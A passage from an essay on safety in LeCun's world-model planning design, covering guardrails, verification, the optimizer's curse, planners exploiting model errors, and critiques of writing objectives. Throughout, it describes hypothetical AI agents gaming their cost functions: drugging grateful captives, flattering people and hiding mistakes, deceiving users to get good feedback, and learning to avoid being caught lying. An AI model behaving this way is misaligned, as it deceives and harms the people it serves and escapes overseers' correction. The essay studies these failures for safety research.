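for a change Δ in the input. For a three-layer network with an overall bound of 1.5, β is at most 104. A change of 0.1 could therefore cause an error of up to 0.52, and a change of 0.01 an error of about 0.005. This is a bound on how far the approximation departs from the network. It doesn't limit how far the network departs from the world.

In the main comparison, 21% of the method's episodes ended in a violation, against 25% for each of two sampling planners that drew 128 times as many action sequences. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when Younger pooled all six models with the same planning horizon. The sampling planners also treated safety as a constraint, by ranking every unsafe sequence below every safe one, so the experiment compares two ways of searching under a constraint, not a constraint with a weighted penalty. The method needed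 to start from a sampled plan, and it failed in 58% of episodes when it started from its own previous plan.

The planner certifies a plan when the plan satisfies the barrier at every step in the model and no small change would improve it. On the easier task with no safety margin, it certified 97% of its plans, yet 57% of episodes ended in a violation. An episode can last 1,000 steps, and one bad step is enough to cause a violation. A margin of half a metre reduced violations to 7% of episodes, but the robot earned much less reward.

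On the harder task, which had more obstacles, a margin of 10 or 20 centimetres reduced violations from 37% to 13%, but half a metre raised them to 43%. At half a metre, the planner could find no admissible plan nearby on 26% of steps. Over 90% of violations followed a plan that already failed the barrier in the model. The barrier was thus a useful warning, but the agent had no fallback, which Younger suggests adding.

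### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) go beyond penalties and constraints and ask for a quantitative guarantee that an AI system is safe. This requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

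LeCun's design has a world model, and its guardrails could serve as a specification, but it has no verifier. Its planner evaluates the plans it considers, whereas a verifier would have to show that whatever the agent does will be acceptable. Specifications also differ from cost functions in that an agent can satisfy them completely. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores because an agent that can always score better remains under pressure to optimize.

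Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind could provide. Level 1 includes trained simulators that nobody can interpret, and a JEPA seems to belong there. Level 3 contains causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 contains models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and accurate, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and verifying safety for all of them, which amounts to a worst-case constraint.

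They justify this effort by pointing to the limits of testing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. LeCun takes nearly the opposite view in his 2023 slides, where he expects to solve the alignment problem "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems".

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the possible objection that the world is too complex for any model to support such a guarantee. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last argument is weaker than the others, because an agent needs accurate predictions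 only about what its plan depends on, while a safety proof also has to cover side effects that the agent can ignore. Even if the agent's model is accurate, people may be unable to audit it.

Allowing for uncertainty has a cost over long periods. If a model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof of safety over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

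(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is 37%. LeCun uses the same expression to argue that long answers from language models are bound to fail, with e as the chance that each new word or word fragment makes the answer wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because a planning agent can correct its predictions after each observation, but it can't undo an accident, so the arithmetic applies to guardrails against irreversible harm.

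### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Yoshua Bengio, a coauthor of that paper, has proposed taking the judgement of harm away from the agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced his Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory in more detail. The Predictor uses its training data to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Before another system acts, it estimates the probability of specified harms.

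The guardrail compares acting with abstaining. If p is the predicted probability of harm from the action and p₀ the probability if the system abstains, it blocks the action when

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

An action that raises the risk from 0.1% to 1% scores 2.3, so a threshold of 1 blocks it and a threshold of 3 allows it. Raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 also scores 2.3. Abstaining always scores zero, so the system always has a permitted option. But abstaining can be harmful, for instance halfway through an operation.

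What separates the Predictor from an ordinary world model is mainly its training. The training data records most text as a claim that somebody made, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor therefore has no incentive to approve a harmful action in order to bring something about. They prove that

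P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training loss, before training favours any of them, and C is the most by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities are small, on the grounds that causing a disaster would require many coordinated errors and that training contains no signal favouring them. The strength of the result depends on those arguments, since the inequality holds for large values too.

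One objection is that a capable network might develop its own goals even though training never rewards them. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to underestimate harm consistently, which would make it one of the rare dangerous Predictors in R. A second objection is that a model may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to support its answers with explicit statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another, but they concede that some knowledge may never be expressed in words.

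The guarantee also leaves out much of what a planning agent would need. It covers harm that is foreseeable from the available evidence, so a hazard missing from the data may go undetected. It does not cover honest mistakes, adversarial queries or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. In July 2026 the work was still theoretical, with requirements for preparing the training data but no completed algorithm.

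Other authors have built on the proposal. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent checks. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI", which would prove that a device is safe enough before anyone builds it. Methods other than AI would check the proof.

### What "by design" can mean

Each of these guarantees is relative to a model, whether a JEPA, an audited causal model or the Predictor's view of the evidence. Suppose the assumptions behind a guarantee fail with probability at most η, and the agent breaks the guardrail with probability at most δ when they hold. The overall probability of a violation is then at most η + δ. Designers can make δ small, or even zero, by choosing the right kind of constraint and supplying a safe fallback, but they can't choose η, which depends on how well the model matches the world.

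Engineers know the relevant physics of a robot arm behind a fence well enough that "safe by design" can have its ordinary engineering meaning. For a general-purpose assistant, however, η covers everything people might do and every harm the model fails to represent. LeCun's 2023 slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem.

His design also uses one world model both to find plans and to check them, so a single error can make a plan look both attractive and safe. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues separate the two jobs in *GURU* (2026). In their company's system, learned models, including a JEPA, propose actions. A rules engine can veto any action that breaks a hard limit, whatever its other benefits, and a validated physics simulation or similar tool makes the final decision. They report results for aircraft simulation and tracking objects in orbit, where validated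 physics models exist. No comparable reference exists for deciding whether an assistant's advice will harm someone, so an independent check would probably have to be another learned model.

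## How a planner exploits errors in its model and costs

A planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost tends to favour plans whose cost it has underestimated. The plans it chooses therefore tend to have a higher cost than predicted, even if the world model and cost functions are accurate in ordinary situations and their small errors are overestimates as often as underestimates.

### The optimizer's curse

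*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on decision analysis, named this effect. It showed that the chosen option turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

For example, take 1,000 plans that all have a true cost of 10. The planner predicts the cost of plan i as

Ĉᵢ = 10 + εᵢ

where each error εᵢ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two thirds of the predictions are within 1 of the truth. But the lowest of 1,000 such errors is −3.2 on average, so the chosen plan looks as if it costs 6.8, and it costs 10.

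| Plans compared | Average predicted cost of the chosen plan | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 10 billion | 3.6 | 10 |

The gap grows slowly with the number of plans. For n plans it is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, a bound that *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares with more exact methods. Going from a thousand plans to ten billion roughly doubles the gap.

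So far the curse has done no harm, because every plan has the same cost. It also does little harm when the best plan is clearly better than the rest. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures for a choice among three options, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time when the true values are one standard deviation apart. When they are three standard deviations apart, the decision-maker picks it 98% of the time, and the average disappointment falls from 0.54 to 0.07.

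The problem becomes serious when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose 900 of the plans are familiar, with a true cost of 10 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other 100 are unlike the training data, with a true cost of 14 and errors with a standard deviation of 4. The lowest predicted cost is about 6.8 among the familiar plans and about 4.0 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will therefore almost always choose an unfamiliar plan and incur a true cost of 14, even though such plans are worse and make up only a tenth of the candidates.

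### Longer plans and shared errors

If each step of a plan adds an independent error of standard deviation 1, the error for a plan of T steps has a standard deviation of √T. For 1,000 plans of 25 steps, the gap is then about 16 instead of 3.2. Longer plans also give the planner more to choose from. With k possible actions at each step there are kᵀ plans, and a planner that compared them all would face a gap of roughly

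√T · √(2 ln kᵀ) = T · √(2 ln k)

which grows in proportion to the length of the plan. Real errors can grow faster still, because the model uses each prediction as the input for the next.

The curse is weaker when errors are correlated across plans. If the model underestimates every plan's cost by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports that between 35% and 83% of the variance in predicted-cost errors was the same for every candidate considered from a given state. If the example's errors were shared to the same degree, the gap that selection adds would shrink from 3.2 to 2.6 at 35% and to 1.3 at 83%.

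A hard guardrail is different because it compares each plan with a fixed limit, not with other plans. If the model puts every pedestrian half a metre too far away, the ranking of plans may still be right, but some plans that come too close will pass the check. Errors that differ between plans cause another problem. Suppose a guardrail misses 2% of dangerous plans, and the planner considers 100 dangerous shortcuts that all score better than the safe route. If the misses are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one shortcut gets through, and the planner will take it. So a miss rate measured on randomly chosen plans can greatly understate the chance that the agent carries out a dangerous plan.

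Whether more search helps or hurts depends on the size of these plan-specific errors. According to *Search or Scoring?* (2026), when the errors are small compared with the difference between good and bad plans, a planner fails because it never tried a good plan, so it should search more. When they are large, the plan with the lowest predicted cost is usually the one whose cost is most underestimated, and more search lowers the predicted cost more than the actual cost.

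### Byrnes's two generalization problems

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes made a related argument about LeCun's design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to compute a cost such as joy in nearby humans, so Byrnes assumed a frozen network would do it. The network would be trained on video from the robot's camera, which people had rated for things like whether anyone nearby was in pain.

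The frozen network then has to generalize from the rated frames to everything the agent will ever perceive, and the critic has to generalize from the intrinsic costs the agent has recorded to the costs of plans it has never tried. The design therefore depends on both networks producing sensible outputs out of distribution. Byrnes calls both problems adversarial, with the AI itself as the adversary. The AI doesn't have to be hostile, because a search for low-cost plans is also a search for situations in which either network outputs a cost that is much too low.

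In Byrnes's example for the frozen network, the AI finds that films of happy people lower its cost, because the network responds to them as it does to real happiness. It begins to make its own films in iMovie and discovers that certain changes of texture make a film extraordinarily pleasing, and it wants to watch the result on a loop. His example for the critic is an AI that can invent new technology and so has options unlike any it has had before. If the critic mistakenly gives one of these options a very low cost, the search will favor it. People would call this exploiting an error, but the agent would judge it a brilliant idea by its own measure.

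A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost receives latent states rather than raw images. Byrnes agreed that this might lessen the frozen network's problem but thought it could make the labelling much harder. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label might depend on which of those facts the latent state represents. An encoder that discards fine texture could well block the iMovie trick, but it wouldn't necessarily distinguish happy people from a film of them.

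Byrnes also mentions that researchers might avoid both problems if they could interpret the critic well enough to compare its judgements directly with what the designers want. They would then not need a perfect intrinsic cost. His examples are thought experiments, though, and actual experiments so far mostly concern errors in the world model.

### Planners against learned models

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent plans or trains inside a learned model, have known for years that agents can exploit the model's errors. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game. Another agent, trained in a more random version of the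 model that was harder to exploit, survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. LeCun has known about the problem for as long. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) lists a paper he wrote with Mikael Henaff and William Whitney among the early works that described it.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, with LeCun as a coauthor, studied it in latent world models. They took DINO-WM and measured the difference

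Δ = L_env − L_model

where L_model is the predicted final distance to the goal and L_env is the distance after a simulator has carried out the plan. On 50 maze problems, gradient descent lowered the predicted distance well but failed completely to lower the real one, so Δ grew as the search went on. The cross-entropy method, which samples plans and follows no gradients, had almost no gap.

They considered two explanations. The first is that gradient descent leads the model into states missing from its training data. To test this, they ran the planner's plans in the simulator and trained the model on the results. The second is that the predicted cost changes erratically with small changes in the actions, which creates false low points. For this they used adversarial training, in which they nudged each recorded latent state and action in the direction that most increased the model's prediction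 error, then trained the model to predict correctly anyway.

| Task | Gradient planner | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

These are success rates with replanning. Training on the planner's own mistakes, the obvious remedy, made no difference on two of the three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computing power alone won't make gradient planning work. Adversarial training did much better, and its gradient planner took about a tenth as long as the cross-entropy method. But overly large nudges make the model worse, and the method has not yet run on real hardware.

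The cross-entropy method can also exploit errors in the model. Tian and colleagues ran it on released world models and carried out its current plan in a simulator after every round of search. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door into another room. With DINO-WM, the plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The problem was serious in seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tested, where the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems already solved. In PointMaze, the maze task on which Agrawal and colleagues had measured almost no gap, the final plan failed on none of the problems already solved, so the Agrawal result for the cross-entropy method probably doesn't carry over to other tasks.

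Tian and colleagues also compared 50 candidate plans midway through a search on Wall. At round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two plans reflected a difference in true cost, and the rest was model error. By round 20, the true share had fallen to 44%. The optimizer's curse predicts this, because as the candidates become similar in true cost, model error has more influence on which one the planner picks.

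The failures on Wall were traced to a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moved only one. The model learned both rates and had a normal error on its validation data. The planner exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. After training on corrected positions, the model lost only 5% of the problems it had solved. A developer who checked only the model's average accuracy would have missed the fault, and a longer search would have made its effects worse.

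### Remedies and their price

Tian and colleagues tested several remedies on Wall, each time executing a single plan with no replanning.

| Method | Success on Wall |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method as released | 39% |
| Limiting actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stopping at the best round | 56% |
| Penalizing disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correcting the training data | 82% |

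The round-trip check uses a small extra network to estimate, from consecutive predicted states, the total movement the agent must have made between them. If the estimate doesn't match the planned actions, the check penalizes the plan. This adds at most about 3% to the planning time. However, the check lowered success where the planner was already sound, from 100% to 92% in PointMaze and from 67% to 52% in Push-T with another model.

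Penalizing disagreement is the standard approach in model-based reinforcement learning. The planner trains several models, an ensemble, and minimizes

Ĉ + κ · u

where u measures how much the models disagree and κ is a weight. If u were exactly the standard deviation of the error, a κ of 2 would fix the earlier example. The best familiar plan would score 8.8 and the best unfamiliar one 12.0. The price is that the agent also rejects unfamiliar plans that really are better. A new method with a true and predicted cost of 5 would score 13 and lose to a familiar plan that costs 10.

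Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share, as they did in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. On Wall, the five models presumably learned from the same faulty positions, which may be why the penalty helped less than the round-trip check.

A more restrictive approach is to keep the agent close to its training data. A mild version of this, limiting the range of actions, reduced success on two other tasks from 64% to 61% and from 77% to 70%. Byrnes sees some promise in an agent that "wants to stay in the box", but he points out that the obvious versions would cripple its ability to learn new things and do research. They would also weaken the argument that planning handles unforeseen situations better than fine-tuning.

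Designers could let the agent search freely and catch bad plans afterwards. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to Byrnes, suggests a monitor that tracks how much social and selfish costs normally contribute in each context. A new context or an unusually selfish plan would trigger replanning at a higher level. The reply notes that this is no "ironclad guarantee", since the monitor can fail too.

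Bad plans appear to be hard to detect. Tian and colleagues tried to distinguish plans that would fail from those that would succeed, using the predicted cost and several measures of how unusual the predicted states were. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best scores were 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on a cube task. The search had optimized every plan to end in a state that looked like the goal, so the predictions for bad plans looked normal. A monitor based on the sources of the cost might do better, but it would still depend on predicted states.

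Evaluating the finished plan independently avoids some of this exploitation. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how to evaluate a policy fairly by using outcomes that the optimizer never saw. Similarly, a second world model could score the chosen plan. But if the planner keeps searching until a plan passes, it is also optimizing for the second model's score and can exploit that model's errors too.

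Designers can also make the search weaker on purpose. Jessica Taylor proposed a version of this in 2016, called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of plans that the designers consider acceptable, such as the plans a person might make. It ranks them by predicted cost and picks one at random from the best fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so for any kind of harm

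average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average harm under the original distribution

This holds however wrong the predicted costs are. If one human plan in a million is disastrous and q is 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000 per choice. Over 100 choices, it could still reach 1%. The agent also chooses only from the best 1% of plans that people might make, which is a real drawback if it was built to find better ones.

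One round of the cross-entropy method resembles a quantilizer, since it keeps the best 30 of 300 plans. But the method repeats this selection, for up to 30 rounds in LeWM's planner. If each round drew new plans from the surviving tenth, the upper limit on the probability of a disaster would rise tenfold every round. After six rounds, a disaster that started with a one-in-a-million chance could be certain.

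Other researchers have changed the planner's gradients or the model's training. The planner in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) follows gradients through the actions but blocks those through the model's state inputs, where small adversarial changes do the most damage. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains a model to compare the results of the recorded action with those of alternatives, which reduced the real error of its plans. These methods improve planning without the sacrifice that quantilizers require, but they give no comparable guarantee.

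### When replanning helps

Frequent replanning, which LeCun's design already includes, is a good defence against model errors. Suppose each step adds 5 centimetres of error to the model's prediction of a robot's position, always in the same direction. After 20 steps without new observations, the robot would be a metre from its predicted position. If it observes and replans after every step, the gap never exceeds 5 centimetres.

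The experiments partly support this defence. On Wall, a single short search solved 54% of the problems, and replanning once from a new observation raised this to 88%. Replanning helped much less on the cube task, where it raised success from 64% to 70%. A new observation corrects the agent's estimate of the present state, but not its model. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can squeeze past an obstacle, it may make the same prediction every time, and the robot will then keep trying until further training fixes the error.

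Replanning helps even less with errors in the cost function. In Byrnes's film example, the AI correctly predicts that watching the film will lower its cost, so new observations match its predictions and give it no reason to change its plan.

Replanning also can't help if irreversible damage happens before the next observation. Each round of planning is a new search that can find a new error, so the chance of such an accident grows with every round. An obvious precaution is to replan freely when mistakes are reversible and to require much stronger evidence before an irreversible step. The agent would then have to recognize irreversible steps in advance, and Hu found that distances in a representation like LeWM's are a poor guide to them.

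## Whether the right objectives can be written down

Even if engineers could make an agent recognize any concept they named and obey any limit they set, they would still have to decide which concepts belong in its cost function and how much weight each one gets. In a public conversation in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun called the design of objectives and guardrails "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. He and his critics disagree about how hard it is and whether researchers should solve it before they build capable agents.

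### What LeCun would include

LeCun's 2022 paper suggests several kinds of term for the intrinsic cost. Some protect the robot from overloaded joints, extreme heat and a low battery, and LeCun compares these to pain, instinctive fear and hunger. Others encourage learning or make the robot sociable. Meta AI's own summary, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, adds terms for violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints". The rules about pedestrians and kitchen knives that LeCun listed in 2025 are constraints of this kind.

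LeCun gives a purpose for most of the drives. The last column below is illustrative and not his.

| What lowers the cost | LeCun's purpose | A cheap way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| New situations | Curiosity, and varied data for the world model | Mix cleaning products to see what happens |
| Influence on the world | A sense of agency | Knock things over |
| Company of humans | Social behaviour | Keep visitors from leaving |
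| Praise from humans | Social behaviour | Flatter people and hide mistakes |
| Joy in nearby humans | Empathy | Tell people comforting lies |

Better perception wouldn't help with any of these. A perfect detector of praise still can't make the agent deserve it.

Simple prohibitions are easier to write than goals. For example, a rule against running people over is easy to write because almost any way of obeying it is acceptable, and a robot can always comply by standing still. But prohibitions only cover the harms that somebody thought to list.

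The paper doesn't suggest values for the weights that balance these drives. If a new experience lowers the cost by 2 and a bystander's pain raises it by 5, the agent would accept hurting one bystander in exchange for three new experiences. Lowering the weight on curiosity would help, but an agent with very little curiosity would learn less about the world.

### Laws, instincts and jet engines

LeCun's case for optimism starts from a comparison with ordinary programming. His 2022 paper lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour: engineers can program it directly, write an objective, train a policy to copy an expert's actions, or infer an objective from what experts do. He is probably right that writing an objective is simpler and more robust than programming behaviour. But an agent that can find unforeseen ways to satisfy its objective will do so even when the objective is bad.

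LeCun has also argued that people already know how to write objectives. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he discussed HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts to protect its mission. He called this a case of value misalignment, in which a machine has an objective but no constraint against killing people. He said societies face the same problem with humans and deal with it through education and law. A legal code sets out what people can't do and the penalties for doing it, so he described it as "the design of an objective function". In his view, legislators have been working on the problem for millennia, and lawmaking and computer science will eventually come together.

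The analogy with law is persuasive. No legislature has a complete theory of human values, yet laws restrain people fairly well, and they also restrain companies far more capable than any one person. But most people have other reasons not to kill, such as sympathy and shame, so the law can concentrate on the cases where these fail. The designers of LeCun's agent have to supply motives like sympathy as well as the equivalent of laws.

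Laws also come with courts that interpret them and legislatures that amend them when people find loopholes. LeCun acknowledged part of this in the same interview, saying that rules can have bad side effects, so people must be flexible enough to break them "when it's obvious that they shouldn't be applied". A judge can make an exception when a rule doesn't fit a case, but a frozen cost function includes only the exceptions its designers wrote in. An agent that could decide for itself when to ignore a guardrail would barely be constrained by it.

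LeCun considered Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics impractical and preferred a machine equivalent of the Hippocratic oath. He also thought it was too early to ask how to design the objectives, because nobody yet had an idea for designing a fully autonomous system. Three years later he published a proposed design, so by his own reasoning the question was no longer premature.

LeCun wants many assistants with different cultural values and political biases, built on open-source models. In the conversation that Digital Watch transcribes, he said the biggest danger, at least in the short term, is that a few companies' assistants will mediate everything people see in the digital world. Having many assistants lowers the stakes of any one company's choices. But anyone who can modify an open system can rewrite its guardrails, so the intrinsic cost is immutable only for users who leave the code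 alone.

In his 2025 reply to Hinton, reported by The Decoder, LeCun noted that evolution hardwired parental instincts. As a side effect, he said, humans and many other species also protect and befriend helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. This is evidence that a hardwired drive can lead to kindness beyond its original target. But nobody designed that side effect, and people still often eat animals they are fond of, such as lambs. An agent with similar instincts might treat humans very well, or only as well as humans treat farm animals.

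Finally, LeCun expects engineers to refine the guardrails by trial, as they refined jet engines over decades. He told Thompson in an interview for *The Atlantic* that an AI system is about as likely to endanger people as the next jetliner is to blow up. His estimate for AI is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, whereas the figure for jetliners comes from millions of flights. He also expects researchers to build AI comparable to a rat or a cat before anything comparable to a human, which would give them time to work out how to make such systems safe.

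Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries, while AI has little regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already has to pass tests and get government approval, and that chatbots don't have to because they can do little harm. This answers the objection for today's specialized products but leaves open who would certify a general-purpose agent, and against what standard.

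Trial and error should work well for a rule against swinging a knife near people, since a clumsy early robot will break the rule in ways that engineers can see and fix. It is much less suited to a drive for praise, because a robot with the intelligence of a cat can't deceive its owners about the quality of its work. Testing that robot won't show whether a more intelligent successor would deceive them.

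### Byrnes's prosociality score

The frozen network that Byrnes imagined for LeCun's social drives outputs a "Prosociality Score". To train it, people rate camera frames out of 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. The score is a weighted average of the ratings, with a negative weight for pain and positive weights for the other four.

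He then imagines that the AI straps people into beds and gives them morphine and heroin through a drip. In their delirium they keep thanking it for leaving the drip on. The table compares this scene with three ordinary ones. Byrnes supplies the scores in the last row, and the other scores are invented. Every question has a weight of one.

| Scene | Interaction | Joy | Company | Praise | Pain | Total |
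|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mending a roof alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helping a patient through painful exercises | 9 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| Cooking for a family | 7 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 27 |
| Drugging grateful captives | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The designers can't fix this by adjusting the weights, because the scene with the captives gets the best possible score on every question. No other scene can score higher as long as joy raises the total and pain lowers it. This outcome also requires an accurate score, and the score is accurate because the people really are joyful, in company and free of pain.

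The objective leaves out whether the captives agreed to any of it. The designers could add a question about consent, but the captives might well say that they want to stay, and a single camera frame doesn't show how they came to want it. A measure of consent would need the history of the scene and some view about which influences on a person are legitimate. Each such addition improves the objective but makes it less like the simple drives in LeCun's list.

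Byrnes thinks it pretty likely that something like the AI buying heroin would happen, but he doesn't claim that this exact failure is certain. He points out that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, although it would presumably feel very good.

LeCun's planner seems to have less protection here than a person does. Someone who has never taken heroin can't feel its reward by imagining it. In the 2022 design, the intrinsic cost scores predicted states directly, so an agent that could predict the scene with the captives would detect its low cost without ever having experienced it.

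Even a sound social drive would be only one part of the intrinsic cost, added to terms for pain, hunger and curiosity, which Byrnes thinks push against human control. He expects such an agent to be torn between the two groups of drives, as people are, and sees no strong reason to think the social drives would win. He concludes that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost, together with a training environment, that gives strong reason to expect an agent that is either controllable or kind and also competent enough for difficult work such as scientific research.

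Byrnes acknowledges that humans have drives of this sort and are often kind, and he takes this as a reason to think that a solution probably exists. But he warns that kindness might depend on growing up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed, which would be impractical for an AI.

He also answers the defence that the 2022 paper is only a vision and leaves every part vague. He argues that if someone proposed to bioengineer a new intelligent species and devoted a few sentences to whether it would care about people, other work should stop until that question was answered. Otherwise, researchers might learn how to build capable, callous agents first and discover how to make them friendly too late.

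In 2023, Byrnes asked LeCun to say plainly whether he considered this problem worth working on. Two years later, though not in reply to Byrnes, LeCun conceded a good deal when he told Thompson that he didn't want to minimize the complexity of designing the objectives. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about the order of work. LeCun would settle the architecture first and "find the details" of safety within it, while Byrnes regards those details as the main problem.

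### Research on reward functions

Byrnes has since applied the argument beyond LeCun's proposal. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published in April 2025 by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, proposed agents that learn from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate and sleep when the goal is fitness. Feedback from the user would adjust which results count. Within weeks, Byrnes objected that such an agent would learn to pursue good measurements and good feedback, and that deceiving the user is one way to get both.

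In another post that year, Byrnes called a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outwardly visible actions and states of the world. If such a function punishes an agent whenever someone catches it lying, the agent can learn either to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught, since both earn the same reward. Human social drives seem to work differently. People can feel guilty about a lie that nobody will ever discover, so the drive must respond partly to what they are thinking. In December 2025, Byrnes called for a new research field to study how the design of a reward function shapes what an agent comes to want.

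LeCun's intrinsic cost doesn't clearly fall on either side of this line. It scores states of the world, which sounds behaviorist, but it scores them inside the agent's own plan, before the agent has done anything it could be caught doing. If the representation included the fact that a plan involved deceiving someone, a guardrail could penalize the plan even when the deception would succeed. This is an advantage over rewards that arrive after the agent acts. To use it, designers would need a function that recognizes deception nobody has noticed, and people can't label examples of that from camera footage.

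Byrnes was still working on the problem in July 2026, when he published notes on alignment through human-like social drives and another post, *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*.

### Whether language models changed the problem

Much of the older pessimism about writing down objectives came from thought experiments in which a machine takes a wish literally. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device that makes any stated outcome come true. Its user asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her body clear. Adding conditions to the wish doesn't help much, because people care about far more than they can list.

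Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that language models had made it much easier to specify human values. His reason was that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. Engineers could therefore get something close to a usable function for human values by asking a language model, without listing every condition themselves. Barnett added that this did not show that GPT-4 cared about those values.

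Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand what people want. In his view, the difficulty is getting human values into the AI's preferences, because an AI could predict what people want without acting in their interests.

LeCun's architecture is relevant to this dispute because it keeps predictions and preferences in separate modules. In the discussion under his post on LeCun, Byrnes says this separation matters for his own work. Even if both modules are uninterpretable numbers, researchers know where each one is and how training updates it. If they had a function that scored outcomes well, they could connect it to the planner as a cost, and the planner would use it to choose actions. In a language model, nobody can locate the preferences. So getting a system to act on good evaluations of outcomes, once it has them, may be easier with a planner than Yudkowsky's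 reply suggests.

However, the function would have to be very good. Barnett's evidence is about outcomes that people might ordinarily describe and ask about, but a planner's search tends to select outcomes that the function overrates.

A planner trained mainly on video would also lack the knowledge that makes language models good judges. Language models learned about promises, ownership and consent from an enormous amount of text in which people discuss them, but in video a loan looks much like a gift. LeCun and Manyika note that learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text, and that animate objects are much harder to predict than inanimate ones. The animate objects include the people most of the guardrails are meant to protect.

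In the discussion of Byrnes's post, a commenter suggested training one model on both text and video, then asking it how a person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes answered that a model trained only to predict the next frame can't answer questions. Chatbots can, but only because developers fine-tuned them after the predictive training. Another commenter suggested training a small classifier of human feelings on the video model's internal vectors. Byrnes agreed that this would work and said he had assumed roughly the same thing all along. He thinks the unsolved problem arises later, when an agent optimizes for what the classifier measures.

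### Language models as cost functions

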